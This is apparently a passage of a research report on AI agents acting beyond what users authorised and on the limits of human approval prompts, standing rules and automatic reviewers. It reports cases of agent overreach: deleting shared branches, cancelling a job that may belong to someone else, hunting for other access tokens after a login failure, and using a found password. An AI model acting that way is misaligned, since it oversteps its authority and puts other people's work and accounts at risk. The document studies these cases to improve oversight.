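The simplest standard compares the agent's action with the user's words. In an example from She and colleagues, a user asks an agent to request 30 dollars from Daniel, and the agent sends him the money instead. Anyone who has the request and a log of the agent's actions can see the mistake. In another of their examples, a user asks the agent to "handle" her payment requests, and it pays her overdue tickets. The user may have wanted to reject the requests or just see a list of them, but paying is one way of handling a request, so the action fits the text. This standard misses many wrong choices because a gap is by definition a situation that the text doesn't settle.

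The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's classic example, from 1958, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Cars are in the rule's core, where its meaning is settled. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are in what Hart called the penumbra, where a judge needs more than the words to decide. Lon Fuller replied the same year that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. He asked whether the rule would keep out a working military truck that local people wanted to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. Under the rule "Never send mail", a message to a stranger is in the core, while a calendar invitation that goes out by email is in the penumbra. The one-line reply to a landlord is like Fuller's truck, because the words clearly cover it but the user's reason for the rule does not.

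A second standard counts an action as wrong if the user would have refused it, had the agent described it to her beforehand. The earlier definition of a policy's error uses this refusal standard. It works well when an agent deletes a flight confirmation as something the user no longer needs. Her words allow the deletion, but she would have refused it if she still had an expense claim to file. However, her answer depends on how the agent words the question and how carefully she reads it. In Yan's experiment, most participants approved a call involving an airport, although the study had labelled the call overreach. Her consent may also not be enough, such as when the agent proposes to delete somebody else's file.

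An agent can exceed its authorisation and still please the user. For example, an agent that can't log in to a database might find a colleague's password in a shared folder and use it to finish the user's report on time. The user never gave the agent that password and had no right to give it. The authorisation standard counts this as wrong even if it turns out well. That is the standard's main strength, because the same action could turn out badly next time. But if authorisation had to be explicit, the agent would also be wrong to save a draft reply that nobody had asked for, so the standard needs to account for what users permit without saying so.

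Finally, a user may regret that an agent acted without asking, even though nothing went wrong. If an agent sends a well-written letter of condolence in her name, she may still wish she had written it herself. The other standards can miss this, especially if she would have hurriedly agreed had the agent asked. But people also regret things they clearly ordered. If a user tells an agent to book a non-refundable room and her trip is cancelled, she may regret the booking, but the agent has done nothing wrong.

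### Regret without an error

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied this kind of regret and named it delegation regret. They surveyed 64 students at Virginia Tech and selected 20 computer science undergraduates, none of whom had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each student used OpenClaw for five tasks with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they gave seven ratings from 1 to 5 and described what had seemed most confusing or risky. The table shows the average ratings for how well the agent did, how much the students trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

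| Task | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

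Students wanted to approve the agent's actions significantly more in the email task than in any other. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview, though most had little objection to the email itself. The planning task drew a similar but smaller reaction, with eight students surprised to find that the agent had saved the schedule as a file.

These figures are somewhat weaker evidence of regret without error than they appear, because the email also received the lowest rating for success, and some of the unease may have been about its quality. The task was to write and send the message. One student admitted telling the agent to send it, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. For such users, "send" apparently means "get it ready and show me", so the agent followed their words but missed a step they took for granted.

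High stakes alone can't explain the reaction, because the assignment check had the highest stakes and the students were least concerned about approving it. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the students reacted to a combination of irreversibility and external visibility, because the email reached another person and couldn't be recalled. They acknowledge that their design can't separate the two. Although they classed the assignment check as irreversible, the agent only identified a file, and the student could inspect it before submitting anything. A better test would include an irreversible action that nobody else sees, such as permanently deleting a private file, and a visible action that the user can undo, such as sharing a document when access can be withdrawn later.

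Another reason for caution is that all students did the tasks in the same order. This version of OpenClaw also sent emails without a preview, so another agent might have caused less regret. On the other hand, the students knew that the email went to a test account, and they would probably have objected more if it had gone to a real professor.

### Three cases from an incident log

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and copies may exist on the user's computer and on a server she shares with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on her computer.

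In another case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared group of machines. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. A third agent met a login error during a task and began to search settings and configuration files for other access tokens, the keys that let a program use a service. The logged case ends with the search. Anthropic separately gives using a credential the agent came across as a typical example of overeager behaviour, and the table's version of this case includes the assumption that the agent goes on to use a token it finds.

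| Case | Departs from the text | User would refuse | Exceeds authorisation | User regrets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes old branches on the server | No | Probably, if colleagues use them | Yes, unless context shows she meant the server | If someone needs a branch |
| Cancels the job with the nearest name | Only if the job isn't hers | If it is the wrong job | Yes, if it didn't check whose job it was | If it is the wrong job |
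| Finds another token and uses it | No | Depends on the token | Yes | Perhaps never, if the task succeeds |

Only the authorisation standard can be used to judge all three actions before anyone knows the outcome. The agent that guessed the job may have guessed correctly, in which case its user would have no reason to refuse or regret anything. But it risked another person's work when it could have checked who owned the job. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocks all three actions. It is instructed to distinguish what the user has authorised from what merely serves her goal, and to treat anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until she says otherwise.

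The agents' reasoning also went wrong in different ways. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. The agent with the token knew that its own login had failed and looked for a way around the failure. The agent that picked the wrong job may have believed that the job was the user's. Checking who owned the job would have prevented that mistake, but no further fact about the token would have given the other agent permission to use it.

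### Implied authority in the law of agency

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is the main summary of US law on what an assistant with incomplete instructions may do. Courts consult it, but it isn't a statute. The agent here is a person, and the principal is whoever he acts for. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants him to act that way.

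Section 2.02 also authorizes acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives. OpenCasebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of a driver delivering a package across the country, who may buy petrol at the principal's expense. In another of its examples, someone hired to buy first editions may sign the purchase contract, but has no authority to accept a clause in it that sends the principal's unrelated injury claims to arbitration. In a 2018 case, a lawyer who handled a client's tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form, and the court held that he had no authority to do so.

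If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the phrase means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context. For example, if an assistant knows that his employer always uses "branches" to mean the copies on her own computer, an instruction about branches gives him no authority to change anything on the server, even if most programmers would use the word more broadly.

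Authority also changes with circumstances. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains that an agent must interpret instructions as he reasonably understands the principal would want at the time he acts. So when instructions conflict, a human assistant could usually treat the request to write to the landlord as an exception to the rule against sending mail, because the request is newer and more specific. Authority can also end without a new instruction, if events should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. For example, an assistant deleting old mail should stop if he finds a notice that a court case requires his employer to keep it.

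The law is thus closest to the authorisation standard, but it includes unstated permissions. It also differs from the refusal standard, because a reasonable belief can be wrong. An assistant who archives a school bulletin that looks like a newsletter may have acted within his authority even though his employer would have said no. If an AI agent's reading of its policy was reasonable and the user would still have refused, the policy was too coarse. If the agent had no reasonable ground for its reading, its judgement was also at fault, though a more detailed policy might have prevented the error.

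She and her colleagues apply a stricter test, treating an agent as misaligned if it acts on one of several plausible readings of an underspecified request without clarification. That makes sense for overdue tickets, where a wrong guess costs money. For archiving newsletters, the agent would have to ask about every borderline message, whereas under the Restatement it could act on a reasonable guess.

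Under these rules, a principal's later regret does little to show that the agent acted wrongly. DeMott describes a principal's consent to ordinary transactions as general and given in advance, so it can bind him to a deal he no longer wants. Consent to otherwise disloyal conduct must concern a particular act, or a type of act the principal could reasonably expect, and the agent must disclose the facts that matter to the decision. The same distinction would suit AI agents, with standing rules for routine actions and an informed decision by the principal for exceptional ones.

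### Where the analogy with AI agents holds

"Necessary or incidental" is a useful test for AI agents because it covers the many small steps that no user would write down. Searching a mailbox is incidental to sorting it, and making a draft is incidental to preparing a reply. If a task is blocked, another access token may be necessary to finish it, but the agent must also reasonably believe that the user wants it to use that token. A refused login suggests that somebody has set a limit, and the agent can report the error instead.

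The legal test is harder to apply to what an AI agent believes. A court can question a human assistant and compare his account with what a reasonable person would have thought. Nobody has an equally settled idea of a reasonable language model, which may have a great deal of information about software and none about who shares the user's server. A model can also lose information during compaction, as Yue's agent did, while a human assistant who forgot an instruction could hardly claim that it no longer applied. One substitute, used by She and colleagues, is to check whether each tool call and its inputs are supported by the evidence the agent had, namely the user's request, the tool's documentation and the record of earlier actions. By that test, a job's name is a weak ground for cancelling it. The check is less helpful with a token, because knowing where a value came from doesn't establish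 permission to use it.

US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so an AI agent can't hold authority or owe duties as a human agent does. A principal also can't sue it or threaten its livelihood. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, therefore use agency law to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for ways to do both in software. They rely partly on the interfaces through which programs request services from one another, which can block an action regardless of what the agent has concluded about its authority. They also find that computer science has no counterpart to an agent's duty of loyalty, and want developers to include it in alignment training. Loyalty is harder to secure when both the vendor and the user shape what the agent does. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law's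 tools are inadequate for principals in the background, but would adapt them rather than abandon them.

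## How many approvals people can judge well

A runtime prompt protects a user only if she refuses the bad requests. In the mailbox example, asking about every message was the best policy for a user who caught 60% of the bad ones, but hardly better than never asking for a user who caught 15%. People with more to approve tend to pay less attention, so they make worse decisions and catch a smaller share of the bad requests. This is called consent fatigue, though writers on AI agents mostly call it approval fatigue. Much of what researchers know about it comes from older technology, such as privacy policies, phone permissions and browser warnings.

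### Why attention declines

People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, an effect psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging to measure brain activity while people looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after only the second exposure and fell further with later ones. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014), in *Users Aren’t (Necessarily) Lazy*, had found the same effect with images of ordinary software, although it was stronger for warnings. They concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from carelessness. If so, telling users to concentrate probably won't help much.

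Less brain activity need not mean worse decisions, because a person may recognise a warning at a glance and still respond correctly. A three-week field experiment measured people's decisions. Students installed apps on their own phones from an app store the researchers had built. They first passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as permission to delete their photos. The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five permission warnings per weekday. At first they refused 87% of the apps that requested a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, while those who saw a changing one refused 76%. A break of a day or more partly restored their attention.

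Five warnings a day is far fewer than a coding agent can produce, so even light prompting may wear down a user's attention over several weeks. The students also started with a high catch rate, probably because they knew exactly what to look for. A user who knows exactly which actions to look for can write "never" rules that the program enforces, so she doesn't need prompts for those actions.

Most requests are harmless, so after approving 200 without trouble, a user has good reason to think the next one is safe and little reason to spend a minute checking it. Akhawe and Felt (2013) suggest in *Alice in Warningland* that frequent false alarms can train people to click through browser warnings without considering the context.

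Prompts also interrupt the user's main task. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) points out that the user has to turn her attention to the warning for long enough to read and evaluate it. Approving ends the interruption, while refusing often means more work, such as telling the agent what to do instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against taking repeated approval as a sign that trust is growing. People may also approve out of habit, because they are tired or to get on with their work.

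Even an attentive user may be unable to judge a request, because the information she needs may not be in the action she is approving (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of problems that agents caused with users' files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effects clear, with a few reports in both groups. These reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often review fails.

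### Policies and permissions that few people read

*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimates how long people would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visit. The policies of 75 popular websites had a median length of about 2,500 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The average American internet user visited an estimated 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours a year, with a range of 181 to 304 hours. That is 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. Based on a test with 212 participants, McDonald and Cranor estimated that skimming each policy for a single piece of information would still take 154 hours a year.

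An agent's prompts are much shorter, but there are more of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 15 seconds each, 200 prompts would take 50 minutes. A user who had to open a script or look up a command each time could easily spend more time reviewing the agent's work than the agent saved her.

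Shorter text helps only if people notice and understand it. In 2011, before users installed an app, Android showed them a list of the permissions it requested. Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others choose and install apps on their own phones. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. Ten of the 24 observed users whose attention the researchers could classify did not know that the installation page listed permissions.

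Understanding was poor too. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered three multiple-choice questions about permissions, or 3%, got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and the average score was 21%. Some of the wording misled people. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card. Only 35% knew that it let the app make calls.

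Three people in the observed group said they used to read permissions but had stopped. Felt and colleagues suspect fatigue, since about 90% of apps displayed permission warnings. One woman had gradually stopped worrying about apps that requested her location because so many did. Yet a fifth of the observed group could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of an app's permissions, so the list did help a minority.

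*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, who found that people also accept consent dialogs on websites with little thought if the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Cookie banners fit this description because they look much the same on every site. An agent's permission prompts do too, since they usually have the same layout and buttons whether the command lists a folder or deletes it.

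### Warnings that people heed

People don't ignore every browser warning. Akhawe and Felt recorded 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome in May and June 2013, using data from people who had agreed to share it. Some warned of sites that spread malware or tried to steal passwords (phishing), and these were almost always right. Others appeared when the browser could not verify a site's security certificate. This can indicate an attack, but badly configured sites commonly cause false alarms. The table shows how often people continued to the site.

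| Warning | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. In both browsers, they most often dismissed the kind with the most false alarms, as one would expect if people learn from experience. But false alarms can't explain why Chrome users dismissed certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users did.

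Repetition may be part of the reason. When a user accepted a site's certificate, Firefox by default saved her choice and did not warn her again, while Chrome warned her on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. She would dismiss one warning out of two in Firefox and nine out of ten in Chrome, although her choices are the same. The saved choice works like a standing rule and spares her eight prompts. The repeated warnings may also have made Chrome users pay less attention to each one.

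In Chrome, people dismissed the most common certificate error 82% of the time and the rarer expired-certificate error 57% of the time. About half of those who dismissed the common error did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue, though an expired certificate may also surprise people more because the site used to work.

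Making a warning harder to dismiss did little to stop people from dismissing it. Firefox users needed three clicks to get past a certificate warning, but 85% of those who reached the last step completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people may make one decision when they first see a warning and then carry it out regardless of the number of clicks. Better design can influence that decision. After Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

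People are most likely to respond well to warnings that are rare, usually right, and clear about the danger. An agent's permission prompts are frequent and mostly concern harmless actions, and many show a command whose effects the user must work out.

### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign that many users were clicking reflexively. It acknowledged, however, that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

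A perfect judge approves 97% of requests if 97% of them are safe. Suppose three users each receive 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad.

| User | Approval rate | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 97% | 30 | 0 |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 97% | About 1 | About 29 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The first two users have the same approval rate, but one catches every bad request and the other almost none. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have proposed fewer actions they would want to refuse.

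Researchers can measure how well people judge requests only if they know which requests are bad, either because they planted the bad ones or because someone else labelled them. The app-store experiment met this condition because the researchers had told the students which permissions to refuse.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automatic reviewer would replace most permission prompts by default, and published an experiment that used planted requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment created for the study, not on their own code or on real projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but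 the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
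| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the reviewer's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people, not the same people over time. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Still, the decline fits what the field experiment found over three weeks.

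The early catch rate of 17% matters more for anyone designing a policy than the later 5%. Testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands before they had much chance to tire, so fatigue during the session can explain only the fall from 17% to 5%. They may also have brought habits from other work or found the commands hard to read. These figures suggest that fewer prompts alone would not make people reliable.

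It is less certain how far the result applies to ordinary users. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and earlier research on browser warnings suggests this matters. Akhawe and Felt describe two laboratory studies in which 55% to 80% of participants continued past a Firefox certificate warning, but the rate in their own field data was only 33%. In one laboratory study, 46% of participants said they continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The warning's wording had also changed between the studies, so the setting may not explain the whole difference.

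If people's failure rate fell by the same proportion on their own code, they would catch about 48% to 64% of the dangerous commands. This is only a rough guess, but it would make a large practical difference, because the range includes the 54% break-even point from the mailbox example. At a catch rate of 13.6%, asking about every message would save that user only about 16 minutes a month compared with never asking.

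Other features of the experiment may have made the task easier than real oversight. The planted command was clearly dangerous, while real overreach is often hard to distinguish from helpful work. For example, deleting old branches on a shared server looks like sensible cleanup. The testers also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

Anthropic has some evidence from real work, where users did have something to lose. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Severe harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. But flagged sessions are not typical, and users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work.

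Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the reported results cover only how many dangerous commands each side caught. A reviewer that blocked every command would have caught 100%, so a full comparison would also need false alarm rates. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that the reviewer is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

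### Fatigue over months of code review

Code review provides evidence over a longer period. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, usually reviewed before the project adopts it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who regularly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. They approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of pull requests written by people fell during the same months, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general.

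Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they have no measure of code quality. The agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and would have found fewer faults to comment on. However, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and the date made little difference. That counts against better code as the whole explanation, although experienced reviewers may also have learned which changes they could safely trust.

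Even in the last tenth, fewer than half of the reviews ended in approval. Reviewers of whole pull requests object far more often than Claude Code users do when shown one command at a time.

### How much to put in one request

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts a task. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single permission requests, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. Like approval rates, these figures need cautious interpretation because nobody has labelled which plans were bad. Many rejections may mean that the user wanted the work done differently.

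A plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a user would object to 3% of individual steps, and each step in a plan carries that risk independently. The chance that she objects to at least one of 16 steps is:

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

So the difference between 3% and 39% could arise even if she paid no more attention to each step of a plan than to a single request. Plans would still be better, because she would make one decision instead of facing 16 interruptions, and she could object before the agent had done anything. A plan can also describe the work in terms she understands. Even if she doesn't know what a command will do to her files, she knows whether she wants old messages archived or deleted.

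A request can also cover too many actions. Suppose an agent asks for permission to delete 400 messages, and the user wants to keep 12 of them. If she agrees, she loses those 12, and if she refuses, she keeps 388 messages she wanted to delete. One approval for the whole batch is as coarse as a standing rule that allows the deletions. If the agent instead presents 380 delivery notices and 20 messages with receipts as two groups, she can approve the first and look through the second. She then makes two main decisions instead of answering 400 separate prompts. A request should therefore cover the largest group of actions that she would want treated the same way.

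Approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system executes. An agent may also come across something the plan did not cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes other ways for people to stay involved, such as changing a proposed action or redirecting the agent while it works. It also cites a finding by Anthropic that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting only helps if the user notices in time and the agent obeys, and Yue could not stop her agent from her phone even though she had noticed.

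Some actions will still need their own prompt, especially if they are irreversible or affect other people. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that these prompts make clear whether the user could recover from the action, which would help her decide which prompts to review carefully.

Prompts about routine actions can also make a reviewer worse at judging the important ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a human reviewer who is reliable up to a certain workload and less reliable beyond it. Sending this reviewer every action let more dangerous actions through than sending only some of them. The result depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed, not one measured in real people.

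None of these experiments shows how many prompts a day a person can judge well. In the app-store experiment, people's judgement declined over three weeks with fewer than five warnings a day, so the number may be very small for prompts that all look alike. If a user can judge five prompts a day well and her agent would produce 200, she has to settle the other 195 another way, such as by approving plans or writing standing rules.

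## What happens when users write standing rules

One standing rule can replace many prompts. To write it, the user has to decide how to handle cases she hasn't seen yet and describe them in a way the program can recognise, both of which are difficult.

### Four rules for a simulated day

In August 2026, Yan compared rules that users wrote themselves with two other designs. The participants were 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each spent about 11 minutes on the study, supervising a simulated assistant through one day of email, calendar entries and travel.

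Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a 35-dollar ride to the airport, served the day's stated goals. Yan labelled the other seven overreach because the assigned task did not call for them. They included buying a lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

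| | Approve each action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. Yan estimates the gap at 20.1 percentage points compared with approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points compared with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8), after adjusting for differences between actions and their order. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In each of the three groups, most of the required actions ran.

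The rules themselves let few overreach actions through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

On every one of the seven actions, people who had written rules approved more often than people who had not.

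| Overreach action | Approve each action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for 12 dollars | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a lounge pass for 25 dollars | 32% | 39% | 61% |
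| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Selection could explain part of this. Someone with a "never" rule for private information saw no prompt about her messages, so the people who did see one were probably more permissive. But even if we count everything the "never" rules blocked as a refusal, 60% of the overreach still ran, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. Consent fatigue doesn't fit as an explanation, because the people with rules saw fewer prompts. Yan's data can't show the reason, but perhaps people who had just set limits assumed that whatever reached them was within those limits.

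Participants also gave the rules little thought. Subtracting the time they spent on prompts from their total leaves about 31 seconds for the four rules, or about 8 seconds each. The group without rules also spent about 8 seconds on a single prompt, although a rule on sending and publishing would decide five actions that day. Participants would not have to write the rules again, so a second day would have saved about 45 seconds compared with approving everything.

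### Why most of the rules said "ask"

Before the simulated day, participants judged two examples in each category. For deletion, one example was clearly junk or an obvious duplicate, and the other was an old record that the user had not asked the assistant to touch. The participants' answers help explain the rules they wrote afterwards.

| Answers to the two examples | Cases | Became an "ask" rule |
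|---|---|---|
| Different | 66 | 53 |
| Both "ask" | 52 | 51 |
| Both "allow" or both "never" | 22 | 10 |

Almost half of the "ask" rules came from people who wanted different verdicts on two cases in the same category. The category was too coarse for them, and "ask" was the only rule that let them decide each case separately. Nearly as many came from people who wanted the assistant to ask in both cases, and a finer category might not have changed their choice. A few came from people who had given the same firm answer in both cases but still did not make it a rule.

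The categories really were mixed. The table shows how many of the day's actions each firm verdict would have got wrong, by Yan's labels.

| Category | Required actions | Overreach actions | Wrong under "allow" | Wrong under "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend money | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Send or publish | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Delete | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Private information | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Four very coarse rules could have done about as well as a person deciding case by case. The best four firm verdicts, chosen with hindsight, were "never" for spending and private information and "allow" for the other two. They would have got four actions wrong without showing any prompts. People who approved each action got about 3.5 wrong with 18 prompts, and people who wrote their own rules got at least 4.5 wrong with 11 prompts.

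Counting all errors equally makes those four rules look better than they are, though. One of their errors permanently deletes a timesheet, while a "never" rule for deletion would only have kept a promotional email and a duplicate itinerary. A careful user would accept those two small errors to avoid the large one. Participants also couldn't know in advance what would come up that day. A "never" rule suited private information perfectly, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

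The experiment has other weaknesses. Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited 19 more for the rules group alone. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap between writing rules and approving each action was even larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them wrote rules. The actions followed a script, and nobody risked real money or data, which may have made people more willing to approve the actions.

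The labels are also debatable. By the refusal standard, the call to the airport was hardly overreach. Without it, people still approved more overreach prompts with their own rules (61%) than with automatic review (40%) or when they decided on everything (32%). In any case, approval is a poor guide to people's settled wishes. In the rules group, 56 prompts concerned an action that the participant had earlier said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

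### Connecting plain words to tools

A rule such as "never delete anything" works only if the program can identify which tools delete things. In Yan's permission software, a language model sorts each tool into categories based on its name, description and list of inputs. Three people independently labelled 120 tools. Yan refined the model's instructions on 20 of these and tested the model on the other 100. Its main label matched theirs 90% of the time, and its full set of labels matched 69% of the time.

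Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and had a false alarm rate of 4%. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the miss rate to 11% but raised the false alarm rate to 7%. Most of the mistakes remained because the model had made them confidently. Yan deliberately chose many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so misses may be rarer in everyday use.

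These errors didn't affect the experiment with participants, because it used fixed categories that Yan had checked by hand. In a real product, they would add to the mistaken approvals. The software also classifies each tool as a whole, regardless of what a particular call will do, so it helps little with the command line.

### How rules become broader in use

Yan's participants saw about eleven prompts in one short session. Users of coding agents may see hundreds a day, and they write different rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one "allow" rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python.

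A rule that lets an agent run an interpreter such as Python is broader than it looks. It permits almost anything, because a script can contain any code. Anthropic doesn't state whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote an almost unlimited one, while if they are shares of rule writers, about half did. Even that half is a quarter of all users.

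The drift happens because a narrow rule on commands misses small variations, as the `curl` and `git push` examples showed, so the user keeps widening the rule until the prompts stop. Anthropic reports that the share is growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

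Neither Yan nor Anthropic followed individual users over time, and the two groups of users differ in more than experience. Still, one result could plausibly lead to the other. A new user might choose "ask" because she can't foresee the cases, then, as the prompts pile up, replace it with an "allow" rule that covers far more than she has ever approved. Claude Code now limits the damage by ignoring the broadest "allow" rules while its automatic reviewer is on, because they would let commands skip the review.

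### Ways to state and enforce a policy

Designers have tried many alternatives to a short menu of verdicts. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and separated three steps: the user specifies a policy, the system derives an internal version of it, and a mechanism enforces that version when the agent acts. The 21 proposals differ widely in how the user specifies the policy. The table adds up to 22 because one proposal offers two methods.

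| How the user specifies the policy | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 6 |
| A choice from fixed options | 5 |
| Not at all, because the system predicts the policy | 5 |
| Security labels, such as private and public | 3 |
| Structured rules | 2 |
| Any rule, including program code | 1 |

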